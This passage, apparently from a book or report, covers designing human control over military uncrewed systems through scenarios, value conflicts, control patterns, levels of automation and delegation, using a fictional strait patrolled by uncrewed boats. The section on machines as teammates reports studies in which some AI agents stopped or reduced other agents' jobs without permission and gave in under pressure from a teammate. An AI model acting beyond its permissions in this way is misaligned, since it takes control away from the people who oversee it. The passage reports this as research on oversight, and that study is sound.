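
### Writing scenarios and finding the conflicts

Once the work has been described, the designer and people who know the job write scenarios. In the normal scenario for the strait, a fishing boat drifts towards the lane, an uncrewed boat warns it, and the skipper turns away. The what-if scenarios are more useful. For example, the skipper might be unable to turn because the nets are out, or the crew might answer in a language that nobody ashore speaks. An uncrewed boat might lose its link halfway through blocking a vessel, or an adversary might send fishing boats into the lane to draw the uncrewed boats away from somewhere else.

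Small changes in the setting can reverse a moral judgement, so the scenarios should vary the features that matter most. Van Diggelen and colleagues list adversary tactics, uncertainty, the presence of civilians, whether the operation is defensive, whether it is lethal, whether the targets are human, and public opinion. No set of scenarios will cover everything that can happen in eight hours at sea, so it is worth keeping the description of the work domain at hand. The purposes and resources it lists still apply when events match none of the scenarios.

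Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and David Hendry set out in a 2019 book, helps designers find the moral decisions in these scenarios. Designers identify the human values that a technology affects and design for them from the start. Van Diggelen and colleagues apply this approach by listing the relevant values, placing them in the normal and what-if scenarios, and marking the points where serving one value harms another. For example, sending a robot into a house to look for terrorist activity protects the community but reduces the residents' privacy.

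A harder example comes from a US colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether families are inside. The soldiers can call in artillery or an air strike, approach and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw. Each option divides the danger differently between soldiers and civilians. Van Diggelen and colleagues find that the legal rules on distinction and excessive harm offer little guidance here. Value-sensitive design doesn't settle the choice either, but it shows the designer that a person will have to make it, and that this person will need time and a view of the building.

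The people who mark these points should include soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians. They need to be immersed in the scenario enough to feel the conflict, by walking through it step by step, helping to write it, or experiencing it in virtual reality. In the strait, a naval officer may regard blocking a fishing boat as a twenty-minute delay, but a skipper could explain that a boat held up that long with its nets down may lose them.

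### The TNO case study

Van Diggelen and colleagues tried this kind of analysis for the Dutch Ministry of Defence. They chose a dog-shaped robot similar to Boston Dynamics' Spot, with cameras, heat sensors, microphones and speakers. It could navigate and recognise images by itself. It carried no weapon, because the ministry does not envisage arming such robots. The researchers assumed the robot would have the abilities they expected to be available in about eight years, so it would work without continuous supervision but cope with surprises less well than a person.

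The scenario is set in Maresland, a fictional country where a UN-backed mission is trying to restore peace despite a separatist and terrorist group. An explosion, which may have been an accident or an attack, has hit a flat in a medium-sized town. One military team searches for and rescues victims. Another covertly gathers intelligence on possible perpetrators and tries to prevent a second attack. Each team has three soldiers on foot and five robots. The researchers placed the robots both within sight and out of sight, had them search a house semi-autonomously and help sort victims by urgency, and cut their network connection. They gave the robots no moral reasoning so that the dilemmas would become apparent.

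Eight soldiers walked through the mission in virtual reality on a treadmill. Several thought human control was important but did not want it to increase their workload, for instance by making them approve many of the robot's activities. They felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. They also found it hard to be sure that a robot they could see wasn't hostile.

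A week later the soldiers returned for a values workshop, where they went through the scenario again and helped build a map of values. They discussed justice, peace, safety, health, privacy, good relations with residents, speed and care as values for the mission. One soldier said that troops who wanted to avoid all risk to themselves might as well have stayed at home, and another would always put care before speed. They wanted the robots to be effective, reliable and transparent. They emphasised trust, training and accountability in working with the robots, and expected trust to grow slowly and vanish quickly. They wanted people to keep deciding which victims to treat first. They also noticed that a robot with a viewpoint 70 centimetres high could miss a victim whom a standing person would see.

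The researchers drew several requirements for the next version from the two sessions:

- Limit the communication load on the soldiers, possibly by settling more in advance.
- Help soldiers keep track of each robot's location and activities.
- Keep the robots together with people, since a robot cannot arrest anyone and its appearance may warn the enemy that troops are coming.
- Do not use the robots on missions that require silence.
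- Enable the robots to time and carry out pre-planned instructions, including instructions for foreseeable departures from the plan.

Some of these conflict with each other. Every report from a robot out of sight helps a soldier keep track of it but also adds to the communication load. Keeping the robots close to people reduces the benefit of sending a machine into a damaged building first. Finding an acceptable balance would require further design and testing.

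This exploratory study can't show that any team design gives people more control than another, because the researchers compared no alternatives. It also included only eight soldiers, too few to show how common their concerns are in an army. The soldiers mainly reported how much control they felt they had, which may differ from their power to change the outcome. The robots were projections of future technology, so nobody could observe how the real image recognition would fail. The values discussed in the workshop came from military participants, and a resident of the damaged building might have ranked privacy or speed differently. The study is better evidence that the procedure can expose problems early, because even one soldier noticing the height of the camera gives the designer enough reason to check it.

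### Recording each decision

For every conflict that the scenarios expose, the designer records who decides, what that person must know, and how long they have to decide. The designer should settle who decides before working out what they must know. *Integrated System Design* quotes Kim Vicente, one of the method's main theorists, as saying that the division of work determines what information each actor needs. If the chosen person cannot get that information, the designer has to change the equipment or give the decision to someone else.

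The commander has less time to decide than a vessel takes to reach the lane. A fishing boat one nautical mile away and approaching at 12 knots will arrive in five minutes. If sending the pictures ashore and the order back takes one minute, and the uncrewed boat needs two minutes to get into position, the commander has two minutes to decide. A speedboat at 30 knots covers the same mile in two minutes, less than the three needed for communication and manoeuvre. In that case, someone must have decided beforehand, or the uncrewed boat must let the speedboat pass.

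The first version of the record for the strait might look like this, with invented times that exercises would have to correct.

| Moral decision | Values in conflict | Who decides | What that person must know | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How closely to film fishing crews | Security of the lane; privacy | Planner | Who fishes there; who will see the pictures | Days, before the mission |
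| Whether to warn a vessel away | Safety of supply ships; the crew's livelihood | Operator | Its course and speed; whether its nets are out | Several minutes |
| Whether to block a vessel | Safety of supply ships; safety of the crew | Commander | Whether it can turn; the sea state; how it answered the warning | About two minutes |
| Whether to leave the watch to help a crew in distress | Life; security of the lane | Commander | How serious the danger is; who else could help | A few minutes |
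| What a boat does if it loses its link while blocking | Safety of supply ships; safety of the crew | Planner, with the commander's approval | Where links fail; what the boat can detect unaided | Hours before the mission, none once the link fails |

These entries narrow the choice of control pattern, a reusable arrangement of who controls what, when and how. They also reveal decisions that nobody can make well. For example, if the planner doesn't know whether an uncrewed boat can detect nets, no one has a sound basis for deciding what the boat should do when the link fails.

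### Approved operating conditions

If a decision has no good entry, the designer can restrict the situations in which the machine acts on its own. It is then approved to operate only in conditions where people judge its behaviour, given its design, to be morally acceptable. The technical literature calls these conditions the moral operational design domain, after a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a car's automation is designed to work. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper by engineers, philosophers and designers, widened the term to cover what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. Its example is a hammer, which can be used as a weapon but whose acceptable use is driving nails.

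Goalkeeper, for example, is a rapid-fire naval gun from the defence company Thales that can fire autonomously. Van Diggelen and colleagues report that crews use this mode only in open water and against fast incoming missiles. Falling debris is less likely to hurt anyone in open water, and such missiles are easy to identify.

The gun can do more than these conditions allow. Thales (2018) reported that an upgraded Goalkeeper had passed sea trials against surface as well as air targets. Deagel's announcement *Thales to Update 16 Royal Dutch Navy Goalkeeper Close-In Weapon Systems* (2012) described an enhanced mode for surface targets, including speedboats. Neither source indicates that the Dutch navy lets the gun engage boats without a person's decision. Success in the trials doesn't settle whether the autonomous mode should cover boats, because a speedboat, unlike a missile, may be carrying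 attackers, smugglers or a family.

Van Diggelen and colleagues would restrict armed land robots in a similar way, allowing them on open battlefields but not in cities. They prefer this to a complete ban because a ban could expose soldiers to fire that a robot might have faced for them. These restrictions can fail when the setting changes during an operation. Refugees may cross a battlefield, for example, or a fishing fleet may enter open water. The restrictions should therefore state who checks that their conditions still hold and what the machine does when they don't.

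Some limits are easy to build in. A geofence keeps a boat inside a mapped area, and aircraft protection systems block commands that would take the aircraft beyond safe flight. A designer could similarly stop an uncrewed boat from coming within 100 metres of another vessel. Moral limits are harder to enforce. *Meaningful human control* considers setting guaranteed probabilities for outcomes, but doubts that these would hold in real use. It also expects the boundaries to remain blurred, because people disagree and some values are hard to measure. People therefore have to understand where the limits are uncertain and decide when the team may depart from them.

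Van Diggelen and colleagues conclude that people should not use a system under any conditions if it can do great harm and behaves too unpredictably for people to control. Two Dutch advisory bodies, the Advisory Council on International Affairs and the CAVV, went further in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021). They concluded that no one can use fully autonomous weapons in accordance with international humanitarian law, and called for a ban. A system that became more predictable might no longer fall under van Diggelen and colleagues' conclusion, but the advisory bodies' conclusion covers all fully autonomous weapons.

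The designer can also apply this test to a single function. Suppose trials show that the uncrewed boats can't detect nets, crews often misunderstand the warnings, and the link tends to fail near the fishing grounds. There may then be no acceptable conditions for using the boats to block vessels in this strait, but the navy could still use them to watch it.

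## Choosing a pattern of control

The record of moral decisions shows who makes each one, but not how that person's choice reaches the machine. The commander in the strait could steer a boat into a vessel's path, approve a manoeuvre that the boat proposes, or write a rule before the boats sail. These are different patterns of control, which researchers call team design patterns. The idea has spread beyond TNO. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) proposes such patterns for organising the work of people and AI in military headquarters.

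### The building blocks

In their 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues build patterns by separating moral tasks from other tasks and assigning each to a person, a machine or both. For example, a boat can correct its course for the current on its own, but a person alone decides whether it should leave its post to help a crew in distress.

People and machines can perform some moral tasks together. The authors hold that a machine can't perform a moral task by itself, because it can't appreciate the emotional impact of a decision. But it may support the person performing the task, for example by comparing courses of action or predicting risks. That person might follow the software blindly or ignore it. To prevent both, the authors suggest having the software explain its advice.

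A person can also watch a machine to make sure that it stays out of moral matters. Watching achieves little unless the design specifies what happens when a moral matter comes up, so the chapter pairs it with a takeover. The soldier who sends the surveillance drone higher when civilians appear uses this arrangement. It works only if the soldier is free to act and already knows the situation. It also makes the soldier a failsafe for the rest of the flight, which the chapter describes as a dull and time-consuming job.

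The planner's altitude limit settles the moral part of the task before take-off, so the soldier has less of this work to do. A designer can also combine the two arrangements, which is useful when the plan is probably but not certainly right.

Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that patterns support human control but do not guarantee it. A diagram of a takeover does not show whether the soldier has been following the flight for ten minutes or has just turned from another screen.

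### Five patterns and their demands

A year later, van Diggelen and colleagues arranged the options into five larger patterns, ordered by how hard they are to design, test and assign responsibility for. They stress that none is inherently better than the others.

Under real-time control, the machine responds as soon as a person gives a command, and the person sees the result and can correct it. The person may fly the machine remotely, or supervise it and step in. Either way, they need situation awareness, an accurate understanding of what is happening now, including what the machine is doing. The authors extend this to ethical and legal facts, so a soldier flying a Black Hornet, a small reconnaissance drone, should know whose yard the camera is showing as well as where the drone is.

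Several people can share real-time control when it becomes too much for one. The crew of the MQ-9 Reaper, an American aircraft used for surveillance and strikes, often consists of a pilot, a sensor operator, a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. Each member can work with only part of the information, but the crew as a whole needs all of it, so a poor voice link between the pilot and the analyst can weaken control of the aircraft.

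Prior control suits machines that nobody can direct during the task. It requires anticipatory awareness, the ability to foresee the situations a machine may encounter after it receives its instructions. In the paper's example, someone at a base sends a drone over a village on a route that avoids sacred buildings. If the drone encounters a funeral procession, the person may have lost control even though the drone is following its instructions.

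The military example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles for up to two hours in search of a radar with a particular signature and then attacks it without further instruction. The authors consider it to be under control because its user has to predict conditions only two hours ahead and its makers didn't design it for places as unpredictable as cities. That conclusion is debatable if the enemy can drive the radar to a hospital within those two hours.

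In goal-based control, people give the machine a goal and let it work out the actions, as a driver does with a navigation system. They need anticipatory awareness and system understanding, which is enough knowledge of a machine's behavior to predict what it will do in a given situation. The driver doesn't have to know the routing algorithm, only that the route will follow roads and obey basic traffic rules. The authors contrast this with *Slaughterbots*, a fictional 2017 film in which swarms of tiny drones kill people whose photographs someone has uploaded. An operator could hardly predict how such a drone would treat a lookalike, a half-hidden face or a target among bystanders, so the authors judge it insufficiently controllable and unethical.

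Goal-based control is harder for people than it seems. Van Diggelen and colleagues introduce it for highly unpredictable settings, but someone must still foresee the situations that matter there. It only spares planners from prescribing an action for each one. A planner who never thought of a funeral procession will not know what a drone that has been given a goal will do when it encounters one.

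In the teaming pattern, people and machines coordinate when they need to and work without contact in between. In the paper's hypothetical example, two soldiers and two dog-shaped robots clear a house. One robot finds a hidden compartment and alerts the soldiers, and the other uses thermal imaging to lead them to an insurgent in a closet. The soldiers must have good reason to trust that the robots will pursue the right goals and make contact when necessary. This trust grows slowly, and the soldiers have to stay ready to act.

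| Pattern | What people need | What the machine needs | What the task or setting must allow | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Situation awareness | Exact execution of commands; no AI required | A reliable link; a pace people can follow | Black Hornet |
| Distributed real-time | Complete situation awareness across the group; good communication | As for real-time control | Reliable links to the machine and among the people | Reaper |
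| Prior | Anticipatory awareness | The ability to carry out a precise plan unaided | Events that stay close to the plan | Harpy |
| Goal-based | Anticipatory awareness; system understanding | Software that turns goals into actions and can explain its behaviour | Situations in which people can predict those actions | Car navigation |
| Teaming | Justified trust; readiness to act | A grasp of its partners, of when to communicate, and of how tasks depend on each other | Time for trust to develop; contact when the team needs it | House search (imagined) |

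The authors concede that their choice of these five patterns is somewhat arbitrary. They derive them from three design dimensions with three options each, which gives 27 combinations. People may control a machine's actions, its goal, or an activity they share with it. The controllers may be one person, several people, or people and machines together. Control may take place in real time, beforehand, or somewhere between the two, and teaming needs the last of these.

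Some of the other 22 combinations are already in use. In a car with lane assist, driver and machine steer together in real time. An operator who moves a ship by setting waypoints controls its goal in real time. A US Air Force test in October 2026 used the same combination as the ship. According to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave broad tactical orders to one uncrewed jet, whose software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat. The Air Force has not disclosed the tasks, so it's unclear how much the pilot left to the software. Orders to fly to a waypoint and to defeat another aircraft both count as goals, but they leave the machine very different amounts of freedom. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept this and treat actions and goals as a continuum. A designer therefore has to write down the goal itself,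 because the name of the combination doesn't specify how much freedom the machine has.

According to the 2024 paper, goal-based control would not keep a machine under control if its goal were as abstract as winning the battle. Hussein Abbass, a co-author of that paper, has since helped to make a case for broader delegation in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026). Hepworth and colleagues argue that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They would replace it with meaningful human command, modelled on mission command, in which a leader states the intent, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome and trusts subordinates to decide how to achieve it.

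Their proposal fits the direction of the F-22 test, and it would spare commanders a lot of work. But mission command relies on qualities that a commander can usually assume in a trained officer. The Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues use makes mutual trust depend on competence in the assigned task, and makes shared understanding a core requirement for initiative. They answer "yes and no" to the question of whether several of the principles can apply to machines. Until a commander can predict how a boat will interpret a statement of intent, giving it one is a form of goal-based control in which the goal is unusually vague.

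### Eight levels of automation

The five patterns do not specify how much of the work the machine does at each step. An operator with real-time control might search the raw video or see only the three vessels that the software has flagged as suspicious. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues at TNO, 2026) offers a finer scale for this choice. It adapts eight levels of automation that NASA engineers published in 2003 for human spaceflight, names each level, and states whether the person is in the loop (actively involved), on the loop (watching and able to intervene) or out of it.

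| Level | Name | Division of work | Person's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | The person does everything without automation | Is the loop |
| 2 | Operated | The person does every step and uses automation as a tool | In |
| 3 | Informed | The person creates and assigns tasks; the machine carries them out under strict supervision | In |
| 4 | Task delegation | The machine proposes tasks and the person selects one; if the person doesn't choose in time, the machine proceeds | In |
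| 5 | Play delegation | The person sets goals and constraints; the machine picks a prepared plan, which the person can veto before it starts | On |
| 6 | Goal delegation | The machine works out the best option and starts it; the person can intervene only afterwards | On |
| 7 | Mission delegation with veto | The machine runs the mission, informs the person only if the situation requires it, and accepts an override only after it has begun to act | On |
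| 8 | Mission delegation | The person sets the mission goal and can neither follow nor change what happens next | Out |

A designer can set the level separately for each of four steps: observing, orienting (interpreting the observations), deciding and acting. The software on an uncrewed boat might observe at level 6, picking out vessels and filtering the data on its own, while the operator decides at level 2, a difference that a single number for the whole boat would not show.

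The position labels can be misleading. Level 4 counts as "in the loop", but the machine goes ahead if a busy commander doesn't answer in time. The monitoring role in the revised US targeting doctrine has the same weakness. For moral decisions, a designer should therefore remove the timeout or have the machine take no action when it expires.

Van Tuijn and colleagues tried their scale on a fleet of uncrewed boats doing naval surveillance. They built an operator's screen for level 4 and another for level 6, and showed both to two naval operations experts in a scenario that went from low urgency to an acute threat. Each level had strengths in different situations, and neither was clearly preferable throughout. The researchers then designed a mixed pattern with a new screen and evaluated it in a similar way with two more experts.

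In the mixed pattern, the boats gather, filter and label the data largely by themselves, at level 6, but the operator can look at the unfiltered view. The system then ranks possible actions and shows the reasons for the ranking, and the operator can choose one or create another. The boats carry out routine manoeuvres automatically, such as keeping clear of each other. They wait for a person's decision before taking actions that are critical to safety or could escalate a confrontation.

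The experts preferred different levels for different steps, depending on the situation. This is plausible, and it agrees with the reasoning behind the building blocks, which separate moral work from the rest. But the paper's abstract overstates the result when it says the evaluation confirmed that the mixed pattern best reflects operational, regulatory and technological realities. Four experts can identify a confusing screen or a level that suits an emergency badly, but they can't show how most operators would perform, and the paper reports no measurements of speed, errors or awareness. The paper acknowledges that its claims for the mixed pattern have not yet been fully evaluated.

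They also list its likely drawbacks. Operators may misunderstand who is in control when the mode can change, come to rely too much on the boats' labels, or intervene too late. The text itself contains an example of this kind of confusion. In one place, critical actions happen only after a person approves, but in another they also happen when a visible countdown expires. The countdown is a veto window, the time a person has to stop an action before the machine carries it out. An operator who mistakes it for a request for approval will think that ignoring it is safe.

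### A procedure for selecting a pattern

Van Diggelen and colleagues state in the 2024 paper that a designer needs a compelling reason to use a higher pattern, because each one requires a more sophisticated system. Four features of a task can provide this reason: a fast tempo, the need for silence, poor communication links and a large number of machines. Unpredictability and risk count against the higher patterns. The rule rests on an argument about complexity, and the paper reports no trial of it, but it translates into a usable procedure:

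1. Take one moral decision from the record and assume that one person will control the machine's actions in real time.
2. Check that the person will have a working link, enough time and few enough machines to follow, and that the mission can tolerate radio signals. If so, keep this pattern.
3. If workload is the only obstacle, divide the control among several people who can talk to each other.
4. If speed, silence, a poor link or sheer numbers still rule out real-time control, ask whether a planner can foresee the situation well enough to prescribe the machine's action. If so, use prior control.
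5. If a planner can foresee the kinds of situation but can't prescribe every action, consider a goal, provided that tests show the planner can predict what the machine will do with it.
6. If no pattern passes, exclude the situation from the approved operating conditions, or change the equipment or the mission.
7. Set the level of automation for observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

The sixth step matters because the same mission may have reasons both to move up and to stay down. If a robot is in a crowded building with no radio link, nobody can control it in real time or foresee whom it will meet. Every pattern then fails some requirement, even if the mission needs the robot.

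The procedure begins with real-time control because a simple pattern keeps the system easy to understand, while the 2023 paper advises making moral decisions as early as possible so that people have time to think. A designer can often meet both aims by setting a limit in advance on a decision that someone still makes in real time. An altitude limit, for example, requires little new technology and protects civilians during the seconds before the soldier notices them.

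The procedure leads to several patterns of control for the uncrewed boats. Two operators can't judge every picture from six boats as it arrives, which justifies controlling in advance how closely the boats film. The planner sets a minimum distance, and an operator can still order one boat closer to identify a particular vessel.

The operator usually has several minutes to decide whether to warn a fishing crew, and so keeps real-time control of warnings. The boat can detect the vessel, estimate its course and propose a warning, but it should not send the warning just because the operator has not answered. Blocking a vessel is under distributed real-time control, because the operator sees whether nets are out, the commander decides, and together they have about two minutes. Helping a crew in distress follows the same pattern, with a little more time.

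When a speedboat approaches at 30 knots, there is no time to ask the commander, which justifies considering prior control. But the planner can't know in advance who will be aboard, and a goal such as "keep speedboats out of the lane" would leave each of the team's boats to choose how close to come. Blocking speedboats therefore fails both checks and falls outside the approved operating conditions. The team's boats let speedboats pass and alert the supply ships.

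If the link fails while a boat is blocking a vessel, only prior control remains. The planner should choose an action that doesn't depend on detecting nets, such as backing away through the water the boat has just crossed. This leaves the supply ships somewhat less protected. If trials show that backing away is dangerous near a fishing boat, the designer has to restrict blocking to waters where the link is reliable.

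One mission thus uses three patterns, which increases the risk of confusion about who is in control. A less suitable pattern for one decision may be worth accepting if it leaves operators with one fewer mode to remember. For instance, a designer might have operators confirm every approach to a vessel, even those that raise no moral question, because a single rule is easier for tired operators to remember.

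### Whether machines can yet be teammates

The procedure stops before teaming because van Diggelen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that human control through teaming was "not yet feasible". They said that even the most sophisticated AI showed only elementary forms of team behaviour, and that large language models (AI systems trained to produce text) had brought some progress but not enough. AI has changed a great deal since then, so a designer should check whether control through teaming is still infeasible.

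*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It tested 18 current models on 240 tasks. Each model worked in a small team in which a scripted member caused a problem, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut or by quietly needing help. The researchers scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone, so a low score indicates poor teamwork rather than a lack of ability. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon with extra reasoning, scored 82.2 out of 100.

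Parts of the 2024 assessment are out of date. The leading models passed at least 93 per cent of the tests in which a teammate pressed them to do something unsafe or hide misconduct. On three of the six tasks where Wu and colleagues could compare models with earlier human studies, every model that could solve the task alone succeeded every time, while the people in those studies did not. The settings and incentives did not fully match, and some of the human studies were small.

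But the failures concern abilities that teaming depends on. In a closer study of six models, 88 of 91 failures to take the initiative occurred because the model never noticed that a colleague needed something. The three strongest of those models acted unprompted in 92 per cent of runs on a quiet day but 72 per cent on a busy one. Busy periods are when a military team would most need a robot to notice things unprompted.

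Pressure from a teammate also changed what the models did. When they had to divide resources with a teammate who threatened to walk away, the leading models found the best joint deal in 14 per cent of runs, compared with 84 per cent when the teammate was cooperative. These deals still reached about 95 per cent of the best joint value, and only one of 13 human pairs in the original negotiations found the best deal. The result is worrying mainly because the models usually asked about the other side's needs and then gave in anyway, so an observer who saw the careful questions might wrongly expect them to hold firm.

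The failures are hard to predict from a model's other abilities. Models with nearly the same general capability differed by up to 11 points as teammates. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra noticed that a price rise would affect an absent colleague's order, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 missed it. Opus noticed that a patient was in the wrong place on a surgery list, which Astra missed. The teaming pattern requires justified trust, and an operator who had seen either model succeed at one of these tasks would have had poor grounds for trusting it with the other.

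AI agents also have trouble working together. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each agent served a different user with a single agent that served every user. When the agents had to share a limited computing budget, a team of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, and the single agent achieved 64 per cent. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of agents that did anything fell, from 82 to 25 per cent for one OpenAI model. Some models also stopped or reduced other agents' jobs without permission.

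This matters for the strait if each operator has a planning agent and both agents draw on the same six boats. Giving the agents procedures may help more than using better agents. In a simulated clinic, explicit instructions on booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the single agent. Paliskara and colleagues wrote those instructions in advance, which is closer to prior control than to spontaneous teamwork.

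Research on AI working with human partners gives little reason for more optimism. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) reports a 2024 finding that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication and trust, and that trust declines over time because people overestimate the AI at first. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) notes that explanations help a person understand the AI, but that the AI often keeps no model of the person. In 2019 DARPA, the US defence research agency, called AI's inability to model its human partners the single biggest obstacle to teaming, according to *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024).

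None of these studies tested soldiers and robots together in the field. Wu and colleagues used scripted partners and other models, and Paliskara and colleagues studied office-like tasks, so the exact percentages are little evidence of how a model would perform in a house search. The studies do show that "elementary" no longer fairly describes the best models. The conclusion about control still holds, because nobody has shown that soldiers can know when such a teammate will miss a problem. A designer can let an AI agent alert an operator to a drifting vessel, because a missed alert leaves the operator no worse off than without the agent, provided that the operator keeps watching. There isn't yet enough evidence to rely on the agent to recognise every moral decision and call for a person.

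### The dispute over the word "team"

Rickli and colleagues, writing for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, object that armed forces call almost any use of advanced machines a team. They cite a British definition of human–machine teaming as the effective integration of people, AI and robotics into warfighting systems. A drone operator working with software that recognises targets and passes them to the artillery would meet this definition, although the drone is simply a tool. They argue that the word "team" has no analytical use if it covers every such arrangement.

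In their view, a real team needs shared mental models, a machine with real autonomy, two-way communication and coordination, tasks that move between members, and shared situation awareness. They place existing systems on a continuum from tool to team. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that finds objects in surveillance footage, lies between a tool and a collaboration. The "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside a crewed one, is closer to a team but still not one. Some researchers they cite would reserve teaming for people.

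People still use the term "teaming" loosely. Airforce Technology's *Autonodyne's Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo* applied the term human–machine teaming to a demonstration in which a pilot, sitting in an F-35 on the ground, used a tablet to send commands to a drone in flight. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* quoted the Air Force's chief of staff, General Ken Wilsbach, praising "crewed-uncrewed teaming" after the F-22 test. Neither report describes a machine that understood its human partner or shifted tasks with them.

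In the main reply, a human-factors expert whom Rickli and colleagues interviewed argued that machines differ from people, so it isn't useful to judge a human–machine team by the standards of human teamwork. The argument has some merit. A boat that filters radar data well can be valuable to its operators without any social skill, and a designer who called it a tool might forget to plan how it and the operators depend on each other.

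The reply defends the broad use of the word for the whole arrangement of people and machines, but it doesn't justify letting operators expect the machine to behave like a teammate. People who hear that the boats are their teammates may assume that a boat will alert them to problems, and stop checking for problems themselves. The training manual for the strait should therefore state which events a boat reports, how often it missed them in trials, and what it will never detect, such as a skipper who is too frightened to answer the radio.

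## Designing control in advance

Once the patterns are chosen, the planner in the strait still has to decide several things before the boats sail, such as how closely they may film and what a boat does if its link fails while it is blocking a vessel. The planner must express each decision in a form the boat can follow. Boardman and McNeish list the main forms: bounds on time, place and behaviour, pre-programmed responses to specific situations, and criteria for aborting the task or disabling the system.

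In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller starts from how supervisors delegate work to people. A supervisor can give a subordinate a goal, a plan, things to avoid, things to include, or a policy that ranks outcomes by value. On Miller's account, a subordinate with a plan follows it regardless of the outcome, while one with a goal may use any available means to reach it. A planner who cares about both outcome and means therefore has to give both a goal and a plan. The subordinate must also report when it can't comply, except under a policy. A boat without a communications link can't report, so each of its instructions needs a fallback.

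### Limits on place, time, target and action

A boat can measure its position and the time, so limits on place and time are the easiest to enforce. A limit on the type of target is only as reliable as the software that recognises the type. Limits on action work best if engineers can stop the boat from taking the action at all, for example by locking the loudspeaker so that only an operator can use it. Limits make a good first layer because the planner can set them without foreseeing particular events.

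Limits need careful wording. A boat can obey a rule not to approach within 100 metres of another vessel, but it can't stop another vessel from approaching. If the rule requires the boat to keep 100 metres away at all times, it will retreat from any skipper who steers towards it, and a smuggler could use this to drive it out of the lane.

Limits on single actions also miss harm that builds up over many actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal has a good reason, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students, who tend to ask at short notice. The boats could likewise turn away vessels mostly from one fishing village if its harbour lies closest to the lane. Every warning might be justified, yet the village could lose its fishing ground.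 To prevent this, the planner needs an instruction about totals, such as alerting the commander once the boats have turned away the same vessel three times.

### Plays and if-then instructions

A play is a rehearsed way of doing a task that a person can call by name and adjust, as a coach does with a sports team. Miller's prototype for uncrewed combat aircraft has three top-level plays, including "Airfield Denial". The software already contains the structure of this mission, in which the aircraft fly in, attack and fly out. The operator must add a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, and can specify much more, down to the aircraft's formation. A planning program then completes the plan or reports that it can't, for instance because the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range. In extreme cases, the operator can produce a workable plan for several aircraft with only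 five selections.

Plays are useful for moral decisions because a team can debate and test them beforehand. In the strait, a "shadow" play might have a boat follow a vessel at 300 metres for up to twenty minutes without warning or blocking it. The operator only has to choose the vessel. But this convenience hides the choices its writers made, and a hurried operator may call a play that only nearly fits. The boat would shadow a suspected smuggler and a family in a leaking dinghy in the same way.

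Miller acknowledges that the work was still a proof of concept, without rigorous tests of whether it improved people's performance. *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005), which Miller co-wrote, reports three experiments in which participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays, waypoints or both. The improvement stated in the title is evidence that plays can make supervision more effective. The game had no bystanders, so the experiments did not test how well people choose plays when bystanders are present.

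An if-then instruction prescribes how a machine should respond to a condition it can detect. Hepworth and colleagues describe researcher Kate Devitt's proposal for control directives, modelled on the advance care directives that patients use to choose their medical treatment beforehand. Each directive would set out well-bounded actions that a system may take across a range of scenarios.

If-then instructions become unmanageable when conditions combine. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far more than a planner can think through. The usual remedy is a general rule with exceptions, but Baum and colleagues point out that a new fact can always invalidate an existing permission. For example, a boat may be allowed to hold its position in a channel until a lifeboat needs to pass.

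The planner also has to decide which instruction applies when two conflict. Miller faced this problem with a program that allocated radio bandwidth under commanders' rules, which could overlap. The program checks the rules in a fixed order, typically from most to least specific, and applies the first that matches. In the strait, setting the order involves moral decisions, because it determines whether "stop for a person in the water" overrides "keep the lane clear".

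### Goals and policies

Supervisors who give a machine a goal let it choose the actions, while those who give it a policy also let it choose among goals. In Miller's bandwidth program, a commander might rate the importance of requests for weather information at 0.2 in general but 0.8 when they come from a particular reconnaissance task. Software then allocates bandwidth to gain the most value. Miller recommends policies when supervisors must issue commands well in advance, for circumstances they largely can't anticipate.

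A policy can cover such circumstances because it is abstract, but its abstraction also makes it unsuitable for most moral decisions. In the strait, the planner would have to put a number on a fishing crew's livelihood and another on the safety of a supply ship. A boat would then resolve conflicts between the two by arithmetic, in situations no one had considered. It is better to reserve policies for matters such as bandwidth, battery use and the order in which the boats visit their stations.

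### Weapons control orders

Air defence units have long used a simple form of prior control. Under "weapons hold", crews fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they fire only at aircraft they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", they may fire at any aircraft they have not identified as friendly. A commander can change the order for a whole force with one word.

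The orders leave trained crews to judge how sure they must be of an identification, but a machine needs a numerical confidence threshold. If engineers set its classifier to label an aircraft hostile at 60 per cent confidence, "weapons tight" permits many more attacks than it would at 95 per cent. A commander who gives the familiar order without knowing the threshold has left part of the decision to whoever set it.

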